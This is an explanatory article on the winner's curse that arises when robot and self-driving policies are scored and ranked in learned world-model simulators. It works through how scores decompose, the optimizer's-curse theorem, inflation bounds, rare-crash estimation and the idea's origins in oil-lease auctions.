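# The Winner's Curse in Ranking Robot and Driving Policies with a Learned Simulator

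## How policies are scored and ranked in a learned simulator

The winner's curse is the tendency of the highest of several uncertain estimates to be too high. The name comes from auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value is also the most likely to win it. The same effect occurs when developers of robots and self-driving cars score many versions of a control program in a learned simulator, a model that predicts how the world responds to the machine's actions, and keep the version with the highest score. That version may have scored highest because it is good, because it was lucky in the test, or because the simulator's errors happened to raise its score. Leaving aside any bias that affects all versions equally, the top score therefore overstates, on average, how well the winner will do in the real world. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. The size of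 the overstatement depends on how many versions are compared and what kinds of error their scores contain.

### One evaluation, step by step

A policy is the program that turns what a robot or car senses into actions. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents it as a probability distribution over short sequences of upcoming movements, given the current camera images, the state of the robot's body and sometimes an instruction in words. Most policies in this literature are neural networks. Developers save copies of the network, called checkpoints, at intervals during training.

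A learned simulator, which most of the literature calls a world model, is a model that has learned from recorded data to predict what happens after each action. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a model that predicts how some part of the outside scene changes over time, given the actions the robot takes. A model that generates convincing videos would be of little use here if their content did not depend on those actions. In a conventional simulator, by contrast, engineers build the objects and physics by hand. Several studies use a conventional simulator as a stand-in for the real world because reference outcomes are easier to obtain there.

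A rollout is one simulated attempt at a task, or one simulated drive, by one policy. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, by Choromanski, Devin and colleagues on Google DeepMind's robotics team (2025), tests policies for a two-armed robot on tasks such as putting red grapes into one compartment of a grey box. Each rollout begins with a written instruction and real images from the robot's four cameras, and the policy uses them to output one second of movement commands. The simulator, a version of the video generator Veo trained further on robot recordings, takes the images and commands and generates the frames that the cameras would show next. Those frames go back to the policy in place of camera images, and the loop runs for eight seconds. A person then watches the video and marks it as a success or a failure. The team did this for 80 combinations of scene and instruction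 with each of eight policies. A policy's simulator score is its average result over its rollouts.

Only the first frame is real; the simulator generates every frame the policy sees after that. If the simulator draws the grapes a centimetre too far to the left, the policy reaches for them there, and the simulator bases its next prediction on that reach. Such errors can build up further in longer tasks. In *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a complete episode chains together some 20 to 30 generated segments.

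The judge is the person or model that decides whether a rollout succeeded. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) gave GPT-4o, a general vision-language model, sampled frames and the task description, and asked whether the policy had completed the task. Judging a generated video is harder than judging a real one because, as Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) point out in *No Free Checker*, the judge must decide both whether the policy succeeded and whether the video shows what would really have happened. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe a policy that picks up the right object, which then vanishes from the video before the policy can put it down. A judge that can only answer yes or no would mark the policy as having failed. The RoboWorld judge instead awards 0 to 5 points for progress, so the policy keeps credit for what it did before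 the simulator went wrong.

### Why developers do this, and where the candidates come from

Real trials are slow. Ma and colleagues cite the developers of OpenVLA, an openly available robot policy, who reported needing 100 hours of human work for 2,500 real rollouts. The humanoid-robot company 1X says that fully evaluating one policy across varied homes takes days to weeks, with hundreds to thousands of attempts per checkpoint needed for meaningful statistics. Jeon and colleagues produced 4,186 simulated rollouts of eight policies in 100 hours of computing on a single type of data-centre chip. A simulator can also start every policy from exactly the same image, whereas someone has to reset a real scene for each trial and can never do so exactly.

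Some tests are too dangerous to run on hardware because they could hurt someone. Choromanski and colleagues asked a simulated robot to grab a red block quickly while a person's hand was near the block, and the gripper touched the hand. They later reproduced the behaviour with real props.

Training can quickly produce many candidate policies. 1X says that one round of training can leave dozens of checkpoints. *RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) used 12 checkpoints per training run and repeated each run with 10 random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of training. Developers also vary the training data. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) included versions of one policy that had seen all, half or a fifth of the data for its final training stage. Developers may also vary hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that they choose before training starts. Each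 source of variation multiplies the number of candidates, so five seeds with ten checkpoints each make fifty candidates even if the data and learning rate stay the same.

Many of these candidates are closely related. For example, two neighbouring checkpoints from the same run may differ very little in ability, which makes them hard to tell apart by score.

### How a driving score differs

For a car, success or failure is often too coarse a verdict. NAVSIM, a driving benchmark, combines several measures for each scene. With the weights that *ReactDrive* (2026) reproduces, the formula is:

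score = collision × road × (5 × time-to-collision + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) / 12

*WA-JEPA* (2026) explains the terms. The collision term is 0 if the car causes a crash and 1 otherwise, and the road term is 0 if any part of the car leaves the drivable area. Time-to-collision is 1 if the car always keeps a safe margin, and comfort is 1 if its accelerations and turns stay within human bounds. Progress compares the distance the car covers with that of a reference planner. A drive with full marks on every term except progress, where it gets 80 percent, scores 11/12, or about 92 out of 100. The same drive would score 0 if the car caused a crash.

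Rare events therefore matter a lot, and a small test can easily miss them. If a policy crashes in one scene out of a thousand, a test of 100 randomly drawn scenes will contain no crash about nine times in ten. This is one reason driving companies simulate so much. Waymo (2026) reports nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles on real roads and billions in virtual worlds. Its learned simulator can generate situations that its cars rarely meet, such as a truck facing the wrong way. It can also replay a recorded drive with different actions to test whether the car could safely have gone ahead where it yielded.

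Other evaluations use a plain success rate. In *VectorWorld* (2026), a drive lasts up to 40 simulated seconds and succeeds if the car follows its route in time without colliding or straying too far. *VectorWorld* reports collisions, off-road driving and progress separately. The discussion below uses success rates, but the same reasoning applies to an average driving score.

### The four parts of a score

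One decomposition covers all of these cases:

simulator score = true success rate + shared bias + policy-specific simulator error + rollout noise

A policy's true success rate is the rate at which it would succeed in the real world on the same distribution of tasks. Nobody observes this rate directly, and even an estimate from 50 real trials of a policy that succeeds half the time has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

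Shared bias is simulator error that shifts every policy's score by the same amount, so it doesn't change their ranking. Choromanski and colleagues found that their simulator underestimated real success rates but still ranked the eight policies accurately. To the extent that the underestimate was the same for all eight, it was shared bias.

Running more rollouts does not remove policy-specific simulator error, which differs from one policy to another. *MiraBench* (2026) documents the kind of mistake that causes this error. The robot fails to lift a milk carton in the reference episode but lifts it cleanly in the generated video. Such mistakes can add many false successes to the score of a policy that often fumbles grasps, but few to the score of one that rarely does. *DreamTrue* (2026) found this pattern in the baseline simulators it tested, which inflated success most where the true rate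 was low. A straight line fitted to their predictions runs from about 9 percent at a true success rate of zero to about 100 percent at a true rate of 100 percent.

The error can change sign between policies. Quevedo, Liang and Yang used the conventional simulator LIBERO as their reference and tested OpenVLA on four groups of tasks. Averaged over the four, its success rate was about 67 percent in the reference and about 42 percent in the learned simulator. They then added random noise to the same policy. At the lowest noise level, its reference rate fell to 9 percent, but its score in the learned simulator was 50 percent. The standard error on that score is 15 points, too large to conclude that the learned simulator scores the noisy policy higher than the intact one. Still, the intact policy's score was some 25 points too low and the noisy policy's about 40 too high, so no single correction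 can fix both. The likely reason is that the simulator's training data included rollouts of the intact policy and nothing like the noisy one.

Rollout noise is random error that shrinks as rollouts are added. It comes from the random choice of starting scenes and from chance in the policy, the simulator and the judge. If a policy succeeds in 60 percent of simulated attempts, the share of successes in 100 independent rollouts has a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. Quadrupling the number of rollouts halves the standard deviation.

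How a simulator's error divides into shared and policy-specific parts depends on which policies are being compared. Shared bias is the average error over those policies, and policy-specific error is each policy's difference from that average. Suppose objects vanish in one rollout out of ten, whatever the policy, and any rollout that would have succeeded then fails. A policy with a true success rate of 50 percent scores 45 percent on average, and one with a true rate of 70 percent scores 63 percent. If only these two are compared, their losses of five and seven points consist of a shared bias of six points and a policy-specific error of one point in each direction, even though the same fault affected both.

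Shared bias cancels in a ranking. Subtracting the score of policy B from that of policy A gives:

score A − score B = (true rate A − true rate B) + (specific error A − specific error B) + (noise A − noise B)

The error shared by all policies cancels when their scores are compared. If A's true success rate is 62 percent and B's is 58 percent, a simulator that underestimates both by ten points will score them at 52 and 48, apart from other errors, and A still leads by four points. When all candidates start from the same scenes, as at 1X, a set of scenes that happens to be easy acts much like a shared error, since it tends to raise every score. The wrong candidate can rank first because the policy-specific errors and the remaining noise do not cancel.

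### Fifty checkpoints

For example, a team might have 50 checkpoints of a robot policy, with true success rates that average 60 percent and have a standard deviation of 5 points. If the rates follow a bell curve, about two thirds of the checkpoints lie between 55 and 65 percent. The team runs 100 rollouts of each checkpoint in its learned simulator. Those 5,000 rollouts would take 200 hours of human work on real robots at the OpenVLA developers' pace. The example first assumes that the simulator is right on average about every checkpoint, so rollout noise is the only error. That noise has a standard deviation of about 4.9 points, almost as large as the true spread. The team sees only the 50 scores and keeps the checkpoint with the highest one.

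The team might want the simulator to identify the best policy, rank all the policies correctly, or estimate the winner's true success rate. A simulator can do well at one of these and poorly at another. Suppose, in a smaller example, that policies A, B and C have true success rates of 70, 69 and 50 percent, and the simulator scores them at 78, 81 and 60. The team picks B, which is nearly the best choice. Its selection loss, the true success rate of the best candidate minus that of the candidate chosen, is only one point. The ranking swaps A and B but correctly puts C last. B's score is a poor estimate, 12 points above its true rate. The simulator overestimated the three policies by 8, 12 and 10 points, so 10 of B's 12 points are the pool's average error, or shared bias, and the other 2 are specific to B. Score inflation is the winner's simulator score minus its true success rate, after subtracting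 shared bias, averaged over many such selections.

Researchers who select policies from recorded data have long used separate measures for the choice of policy, the ranking, and the estimated values. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses regret for the choice, rank correlation for the ranking, and absolute error for the estimates. For a single pick, regret is the selection loss. The paper also computes regret for a shortlist by comparing the best policy on the list with the best in the whole pool. This suits teams that use easily computed scores to choose a few candidates for real trials.

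A method can rank policies well overall and still often fail to pick the best one. The method of Kim and colleagues ranks checkpoints without any rollouts, by comparing their predicted actions with recorded successful ones. In its main test on simulated tasks, the average rank correlation with true performance was 0.83, where 1 is a perfect order, yet the method put the best of the 12 checkpoints first only 44 percent of the time. If the top few checkpoints are almost equally good, picking the wrong one of them sacrifices little performance.

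Scores used only to choose among policies can be wrong in absolute terms. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) requires only that they correlate well with true performance. For deployment, *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that a developer may still need an absolute measure of the policy's quality to assess the cost and danger of using it. A team that has promised a customer 75 percent success needs to know the winner's true success rate, not just that it beat 49 other checkpoints. The winner's score differs from that rate by the full bias that all the scores share, plus whatever errors helped it rank first.

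## Why the highest score is too high even when every score is unbiased

A score is unbiased if it would be right on average over many repetitions of the same test. Suppose two checkpoints both have a true success rate of 60 percent, and luck in the rollouts gives each a score of either 55 or 65 with equal probability. Each score averages 60, so both are unbiased. If the scores are independent, both are 55 a quarter of the time, and the higher score is 65 the rest of the time. The higher score therefore averages 62.5, which is 2.5 points above either checkpoint's true success rate.

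The example adapts one about business decisions from Smith and Winkler (2006). A company might pay $50,000 for estimates of what its options are worth because a perfect analysis would cost millions. *The Optimizer's Curse* shows that if the company takes the estimates at face value and picks the option with the highest one, it should expect to be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased.

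The highest score is too high on average even when the team is honest and the simulator doesn't tend to overrate any checkpoint. The first checkpoint's scores show why. If a coin toss settles ties, this checkpoint wins half of the tests. Its score averages 62.5 in the tests it wins and 57.5 in the tests it loses, which makes 60 overall. A team that looks only at the winner's score sees this checkpoint's score only in the tests it wins, where the average is 62.5. A checkpoint's score is unbiased if the checkpoint is chosen before the test, but the winner is chosen by the test itself, and the luck that raised its score also helped it win.

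### The theorem and its proof

The general result covers any number of candidates. Call the candidate with the highest score the winner, and the candidate with the highest true success rate the best. They may or may not be the same one. Write S for a score and T for a true success rate. In every test, whatever the luck,

S(winner) − T(winner) ≥ S(winner) − T(best) ≥ S(best) − T(best)

The first inequality holds because no candidate has a higher true rate than the best one, so subtracting T(best) instead of T(winner) cannot increase the result. The second holds because no candidate has a higher score than the winner, so replacing S(winner) with S(best) cannot increase the result either.

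Over many repetitions of the test with the true rates fixed, the expression on the right averages zero, because the best candidate's score is unbiased and luck in the test doesn't affect which candidate is truly the best. The expression on the left is never smaller than the one on the right, so its average, which is the score inflation, cannot be below zero.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out this proof for students at the Technion in Israel and reproduces two pages of Smith and Winkler's paper. (Ben-Haim calls the winner's estimate minus its true value "regret", a word that machine-learning researchers use for the selection loss.)

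The proof doesn't require the scores to follow a bell curve, vary independently or be equally noisy. It requires unbiasedness only for the best candidate, so the result would hold even if the simulator were wrong on average about all the others. The winner's score is too high on average whenever another candidate, whether worse or equally good, has some chance of outscoring the best one.

The theorem gives the direction of the error but not its size, which does depend on whether the scores are independent. Suppose the two checkpoints in the first example start from the same scenes, and luck comes only from how easy those scenes are. Both then score 65 or both score 55, so the higher score averages 60 and the inflation disappears. If instead one checkpoint always had good luck when the other had bad luck, the higher score would be 65 every time and the inflation would double to 5 points. Smith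 and Winkler expected positive correlation to be the usual case in business, because estimates for competing plans to develop an oil field, for example, may all rest on one guess about how much oil is there. For policies, sharing starting scenes rarely eliminates the inflation, because the same scene can be easy for one checkpoint and hard for another.

A score can also be inflated when there is only one new candidate. Many teams keep a new checkpoint only if it beats the current one, which also selects for good luck. Suppose the new checkpoint is really 5 points worse, and the noise in the measured difference has a standard deviation of 5 points. The new checkpoint will look better in about one test out of six. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the average error in those tests. Here the measured difference is about 7.6 points too high, so the team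 sees an average gain of about 2.6 points when it adopts the worse policy.

### Three options of equal value

Smith and Winkler's main example has three options, each with a true value of zero. The estimates are independent and unbiased, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. Since the true value is zero whichever option wins, the expected overstatement is also 0.85.

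The figure can be worked out by hand. The difference between two such estimates has a standard deviation of √2 and an average absolute value of 2/√π, or about 1.13. For any three numbers, the distance from the lowest to the highest is half the sum of the three distances between pairs, so here it averages 3 × 1.13 / 2, or about 1.69. Because the errors are symmetric, the highest estimate is on average as far above zero as the lowest is below it, so its average is half of 1.69, or about 0.85.

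If three checkpoints each have a true success rate of 60 percent and are scored on 100 rollouts, each score has a standard error of about 4.9 points, and the highest score averages about 64. The highest score falls below 60 only when all three do, which happens about one time in eight. Adding more candidates increases the overstatement, but each one adds less than the one before.

### When the options differ

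Smith and Winkler then moved the three options' true values apart by equal gaps. As the gaps widen, the best option wins more often and the overstatement shrinks.

The 2006 paper's figures for the expected overstatement in this case are much too low. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction raises them from 0.22 to 0.54 at a gap of 1.0, and from 0.05 to 0.21 at a gap of 2.0. Smith and Winkler traced the mistake to the simulation they had used for the calculation. The chances of choosing correctly were right in the original paper. Ben-Haim's notes, written twelve years after the correction, still reproduce the faulty table.

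The next table gives the corrected overstatement, or score inflation, for several gaps. The last column gives the selection loss, which is calculated from how often each option wins. At a gap of 1.0, the middle option wins about 22 percent of the time and is 1 unit worse than the best, while the worst option wins about 5 percent of the time and is 2 units worse. The average loss is therefore 0.22 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.32 units.

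| Gap between neighbouring options | Chance of choosing the best | Score inflation | Selection loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 66% | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 2.0 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.16 |

(All figures except the percentages are in standard deviations of the noise.)

Scoring a checkpoint on 100 rollouts gives about 5 points of noise. At that noise level, a gap of 1.0 means three checkpoints with true success rates of 55, 60 and 65 percent. The checkpoint with the highest score then has an average score of 66.1 percent and an average true rate of 63.4 percent, so its score is inflated by 2.7 points on average. Its true rate averages 1.6 points below the best checkpoint's 65 percent because the highest score sometimes goes to a worse checkpoint.

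### Inflation is not the same as a bad choice

In the table's two right-hand columns, inflation is largest when the options are equal and falls steadily as they move apart. Selection loss starts at zero, because equal options perform equally well. It rises to about a third of a standard deviation at a gap of around 0.8, then falls as mistakes become rare. Smith and Winkler called equal values "in a sense, the worst possible case", since even perfect estimates could not tell the options apart. This is the worst case for the estimate but the least harmful for a team that only wants a good policy. Neighbouring checkpoints from one training run are often nearly equal, so a team loses little by picking the wrong one, but the score it reports may be several points too high.

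*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, separates three quantities that researchers have measured as the winner's curse or under similar names. The first is inflation, the winner's estimate minus its own true value. The second is the winner's estimate minus the true value of the best option. The third is regret, or selection loss, which depends only on which option the experimenter chooses and not on its estimate. If a team subtracts 5 points from the winner's score after choosing it, the inflation falls by 5 points but the selection loss does not change.

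The three are linked by simple arithmetic:

inflation = (winner's score − best option's true value) + selection loss

At a gap of 1.0 this gives 0.54 = 0.22 + 0.32. Smith and Winkler first printed 0.22, and their other wrong entries fit the same pattern to within about a hundredth. Their program seems to have subtracted the value of the best option instead of the value of the chosen one, which would leave the selection loss, here 0.32, out of the disappointment.

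When scores are unbiased, the winner's score is on average at least as high as the best option's true value, as the second half of the proof shows. The term in brackets is therefore never negative on average, so the average selection loss cannot exceed the average inflation. A team that knew its scores were unbiased and its average inflation was 3 points would know that it loses at most 3 points on average by choosing the option with the highest score.

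Picking the highest score can therefore be sensible even when that score is too high. In the example with a gap of 1.0, the top scorer's true value averages 0.68, compared with zero for a random pick, but its score averages 1.22. The statistician Andrew Gelman writes in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), that the curse lies in the over-optimistic estimate, not in the decision.

Gelman considers a decision with several branches, where the decision-maker picks the better-looking of two options in each branch and then averages the estimates of the chosen options to value the whole plan. A robotics team would do the same if it picked the better-scoring of two checkpoints separately for each of ten tasks and reported the average of the ten winning scores. Ordinary noise tends to cancel over ten tasks, but the inflation doesn't, because it is upward in every task. If the two checkpoints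 are equally good at each task and the noise is 4.9 points, each winning score is about 2.8 points too high on average, and so is the average of all ten.

### Where the idea came from

Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, described the effect in 1971. Oil companies were bidding for drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico, and the engineers reported that the region had paid off since 1950 at "something less than the local credit union". The economist Thaler (1988) explains their reasoning in *The Winner's Curse*. Suppose a tract is worth the same to every company, and each company's experts estimate its value without bias. The estimates will still vary widely, and the companies with the highest ones will tend to bid the most. The winner is therefore likely to be a company whose experts overestimated the tract's value. *On Competitive Bidding* tested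 the engineers' hypothesis with a mathematical model and found that it holds well beyond oil and gas sales.

The evidence from those leases is less clear than the theory. Thaler cites Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen, who examined 1,223 Gulf leases from 1954 to 1969 and found an average loss of $192,128 per lease; 62 percent of the leases were dry. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau used different assumptions about prices and interest and concluded that the companies had made money, but they also calculated that 12 of the 18 main bidders would have earned more with lower bids.

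Experimental evidence is harder to dispute. Bazerman and Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects, each worth $8, to business students. The students underestimated the value, guessing $5.13 on average, but the winning bids averaged $10.01. Similarly, a simulator that underestimates every policy by a few points can still score the winner too high if the winner's inflation is larger than that shared bias.

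In 1974 Keith Brown applied the idea from auctions to choices within a single firm. If a company considers many investment projects and adopts only a few, the revenues of those few will tend to fall short of the projections, even if the projections are unbiased for the whole set. In 1984 Harrison and March used the term "postdecision surprise" for the difference between what a decision-maker expected from the chosen option and what it delivered. Thaler illustrates it with a university department hiring. The more candidates the department interviews, the better its hire will be, but the more likely that person is to fall short of expectations.

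Smith and Winkler's 2006 theorem belongs to this line of work on choices by one decision-maker, and they also proposed a Bayesian correction for the estimates. A year later, Gelman, Rogard and Lu published an independent analysis of the branching case, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees". *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) treats the winner's curse, postdecision surprise and the optimizer's curse as names for the same phenomenon, and as a case of regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones.

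### How an auction differs from a ranking of policies

Oil auctions and simulator rankings are both said to have a winner's curse, but they differ. In the auction, many companies estimate the value of one tract and each sees only its own estimate, while in a simulator ranking one team estimates the values of many policies and sees every score. The auction resembles the first row of the table, where the gap is zero, because the tract is worth the same whichever estimate is highest. Policies usually differ in value, so the team can lose by choosing a worse policy as well as by expecting too much of the one it chooses.

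The winning bidder also pays for the tract, so Thaler distinguishes two forms of the curse. The winner may pay more than the tract is worth and lose money, or it may make a smaller profit than it expected. Only the second form, disappointment, applies directly to a team that ranks its own checkpoints. The first has a rough counterpart if the team has acted on the score, for instance by guaranteeing a customer a success rate that the policy cannot reach.

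Bidders can protect themselves by bidding less, and if all of them reasoned correctly the curse would not occur. Working out how much less is hard, because the more rivals a company has, the higher it must bid to win, but the more likely it is that winning means it has overestimated. Capen, Clapp and Campbell remarked that a bidder might feel fine after beating two or three others for a tract, but "how should he feel if he won against 50 others?" A team with a simulator has no rivals to outguess and only needs to decide how far to lower the winning policy's score before relying on it, though the number of policies it compares still matters.

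## How the inflation grows with the number of candidates and the noise

With three equally good checkpoints and 100 rollouts each, the top score is about 4 points too high on average. With 50 checkpoints it is about 11 points too high, and with 1,000 only about 16. The inflation grows faster with noise. If the candidates are equally good, doubling the noise doubles the inflation.

### An upper limit on the inflation

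Let K be the number of candidates and s the scale of the noise in their scores. The winner's error is one of K errors, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Any upper bound on the average of the largest error therefore also limits the inflation, whatever the true success rates are.

The usual limit on the inflation applies to sub-Gaussian noise, which roughly means that large errors are no more common than under a bell curve with standard deviation s. The exact condition is that, for every number θ, the average of e^(θ × error) is at most e^(θ²s²/2). The error in an average of n independent results between 0 and 1 meets this condition with s = 1/(2√n), so the limit applies to success rates and most driving scores.

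The proof is short, and de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, give it for models scored on the same data. Take any positive θ and add up e^(θ × error) over all K candidates. Every term is positive, so the sum is at least as large as the term for the largest error. Taking logarithms and dividing by θ gives:

largest error ≤ (1/θ) × ln(sum of the K terms)

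Now average both sides over many repetitions of the test. The logarithm's curve bends downward, so the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality). That lets us replace the sum by its average, which the sub-Gaussian condition limits to K × e^(θ²s²/2). The logarithm of this product splits into two parts:

average largest error ≤ (ln K)/θ + θs²/2

This holds for every positive θ, so we can pick the one that makes the right-hand side smallest. As θ grows, the first part falls and the second rises, and their sum is smallest where they are equal, at θ = √(2 ln K)/s. The result is:

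average largest error ≤ s × √(2 ln K)

No step assumed that the errors are independent, a point that the lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) make about the same theorem.

The logarithm comes from how fast the tail of a bell curve thins out. The chance of an error larger than t × s falls roughly like e^(−t²/2), so a team needs about e^(t²/2) candidates to expect one error that large. Setting this number equal to K and solving for t gives √(2 ln K). Doubling the limit for 10 candidates would therefore take 10,000 candidates.

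The inflation can grow much faster if the noise doesn't have thin tails. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) lists the worst cases when only the variance of the noise is known. For 50 independent scores with identically distributed noise, the largest error can average 4.9 standard deviations, and this worst case grows with the square root of K. It occurs when nearly every score is slightly too low and a rare one is far too high. The noise in a success rate over 100 rollouts is very different, but the noise in a score that depends on a few rare events can come closer.

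### Exact values for bell-curve noise

The limit overstates the inflation, but for bell-curve noise a computer can calculate the exact figure. The largest of K independent errors is below a value y only if all K errors are, so the probability that it is below y is the probability for a single error raised to the power K. In *Distribution of the maximum of random variables*, Grossmann (2022) uses this formula and numerical integration to get an average maximum of 3.24 standard deviations for 1,000 draws. The maximum lies between 2.68 and 4.05 standard deviations in 95 percent of cases. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates the average for up to 200 draws.

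| Candidates (K) | Average largest error, in units of s | Limit √(2 ln K) | Average top score if every true rate is 60% (100 rollouts each) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 62.8% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 67.5% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.80 | 71.0% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 72.3% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 75.9% |

The limit is about twice the exact value for two candidates and 24 percent above it for 50. It is useful as a guarantee, or when the errors depend on each other in some unknown way. The second column is better for estimating how much inflation to expect.

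### From rollouts to noise

The 4.9 points of noise used so far are one case of a general formula. For a policy with true success rate p and n independent rollouts,

s = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of a measured success rate is largest at p = 50 percent and changes little between 40 and 60. If all 50 checkpoints in the running example truly succeeded 60 percent of the time, the standard error would be 4.9 points, and the top score would average about 2.25 standard errors above the true rate, or 60 + 2.25 × 4.9 ≈ 71 percent. A team that trusted this score would wrongly conclude that its top checkpoint was 11 points better than the average one.

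With 1,000 rollouts each, the noise drops to 1.55 points and the top score averages about 63.5 percent. Ten times the computation cuts the inflation by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The team could also roughly halve the original 11-point inflation by scoring only 5 of the 50 checkpoints, because the largest of five errors averages 1.16 standard deviations instead of 2.25. Removing a few candidates from a long list barely reduces the inflation.

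### When the checkpoints really differ

In the running example, the true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the simulator is still right on average about every checkpoint. The scores vary with both ability and luck. Because the two are independent, their variances add, and the standard deviation of the scores is √(5² + 4.9²), or 7.0 points. The highest of 50 scores averages 60 + 2.25 × 7.0, about 75.7 percent.

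That score is 15.7 points above the group's average. When ability and luck are both normally distributed, the share of a checkpoint's lead that is real is, on average, the variance of the true rates divided by the variance of the scores, which here is 25/49, or 51 percent. The winner's true rate therefore averages 60 + 0.51 × 15.7, or about 68.0 percent. The highest true rate among the 50 checkpoints averages 60 + 2.25 × 5, or about 71.2 percent.

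The score inflation is 75.7 − 68.0 = 7.7 points, and the selection loss is 71.2 − 68.0 = 3.2 points. A checkpoint picked at random would average 60 percent.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* tested this arithmetic on language models that rewrite their own instructions. The researchers picked the best rewrite on a small set of questions and measured how much of its lead over the other rewrites survived on different questions. With 16 questions, between 1 and 51 percent of the lead survived, depending on the model and task. Across nine settings and test sets of 8 to 256 questions, the bell-curve formula's estimate of the surviving share was off by 6 percentage points on average. The estimate was too high where a few rewrites were catastrophically bad, because those raise the overall spread without separating the good rewrites from each other. A few failed training runs in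 a pool of checkpoints would cause the same problem, so a team should exclude obvious failures before estimating the spread.

Adding rollouts helps more when the checkpoints differ in ability than when they are all equal. With 1,000 rollouts each, the share of the winner's lead that comes from real ability rises to 91 percent, the inflation falls from 7.7 points to 1.0, and the selection loss falls from 3.2 points to 0.5. The inflation falls by a factor of more than 7, while the noise falls by a factor of only 3.2, because the winner now leads mainly through ability.

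### More candidates, better winner, worse number

The next table keeps 100 rollouts per checkpoint and changes only how many checkpoints the team compares. (At 1,000 the figures are rougher, because scores near 80 percent have less noise than the 4.9 points assumed throughout.)

| Checkpoints | Top score | Winner's true rate | Best available | Score inflation | Selection loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
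| 10 | 70.8% | 65.5% | 67.7% | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| 50 | 75.7% | 68.0% | 71.2% | 7.7 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 77.6% | 69.0% | 72.5% | 8.6 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 82.7% | 71.6% | 76.2% | 11.1 | 4.6 |

Every column rises with the number of checkpoints. Going from 10 checkpoints to 100 improves the selected policy's true performance by 3.5 points and its reported score by 6.8 points. The selection loss also grows, but only because the best checkpoint in a larger pool is better and the team captures just part of that improvement. If extra candidates require no additional resources, a team that cares only about performance has no reason to shorten its list to avoid the winner's curse.

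When the total number of rollouts is fixed, testing more checkpoints leaves fewer rollouts for each, so their scores are noisier. With 5,000 rollouts split among 5 checkpoints, the winner's score would be only about half a point too high, but its true rate would average 65.6 percent. With 50 checkpoints and 100 rollouts each, the true rate rises to 68.0 percent. With 100 checkpoints and 50 rollouts each, it falls to 67.3 percent, and the inflation reaches 14 points. In this example, testing about 25 to 50 checkpoints gives the best policy, but the winner's score is already several points too high in that range.

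All of this assumes that the extra checkpoints are as good on average as the first ones. If they are worse, they can also make the choice worse. Suppose a team has one checkpoint with a true rate of 65 percent and adds 49 with true rates of 60 percent. With 100 rollouts each, the better checkpoint gets the top score only about 13 percent of the time, and the winner's true rate averages 60.7 percent, so the team would have done better to keep its original checkpoint. A team takes this risk when it adds very early checkpoints from a training run or settings that nobody expects to work.

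### Rare crashes

For driving, the team often wants the lowest crash rate, so the same bias makes the winner look too safe. Suppose 50 policies each crash in 1 percent of scenarios, and the team tests each on its own random sample of 500. Each policy should have about 5 crashes, but the lowest count among the 50 policies averages 0.85. The winner's observed crash rate therefore averages about 0.17 percent, roughly one-sixth of its true rate.

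The average of the lowest crash count can be calculated from the exact probabilities of small counts. A policy has no crashes in 500 scenarios with probability 0.99^500, or about 0.66 percent. The chance that all 50 policies have at least one crash is therefore 0.9934^50, or 72 percent. The chance is 13 percent that all have at least two, and about 0.1 percent that all have at least three. Adding these three probabilities gives an average lowest count of 0.85. In the other 28 percent of tests, at least one policy has no crashes, and the team might report a crash rate of zero.

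The bell-curve method does not work here. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.445 points, so the method puts the lowest rate at 1 − 2.25 × 0.445, which is almost exactly zero. The bell curve is symmetric, but the distribution of counts this small is skewed, because a policy can have many more crashes than expected but cannot have fewer than zero.

The team would need around 50,000 scenarios per policy, a hundred times as many, for the lowest rate to average about 0.9 percent. A score that mixes crashes with comfort and progress can hide the problem, because the other terms may look precisely measured while the crash term is estimated from a handful of events.

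### Candidates that share their luck

So far, each candidate's error has been independent of the others'. Starting all candidates from the same scenes reduces the inflation by an amount that depends on how strongly their errors are correlated.

*Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation Under Dependence* (Tan, Simon and Witten, 2014) analyzes the inflation under correlated errors for studies of gene activity, where researchers pick the largest of thousands of related measurements. Suppose every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. The inflation is then the same as for independent errors with their variance multiplied by 1 − ρ. If all candidates are equally good, the inflation is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be for independent errors with the original variance.

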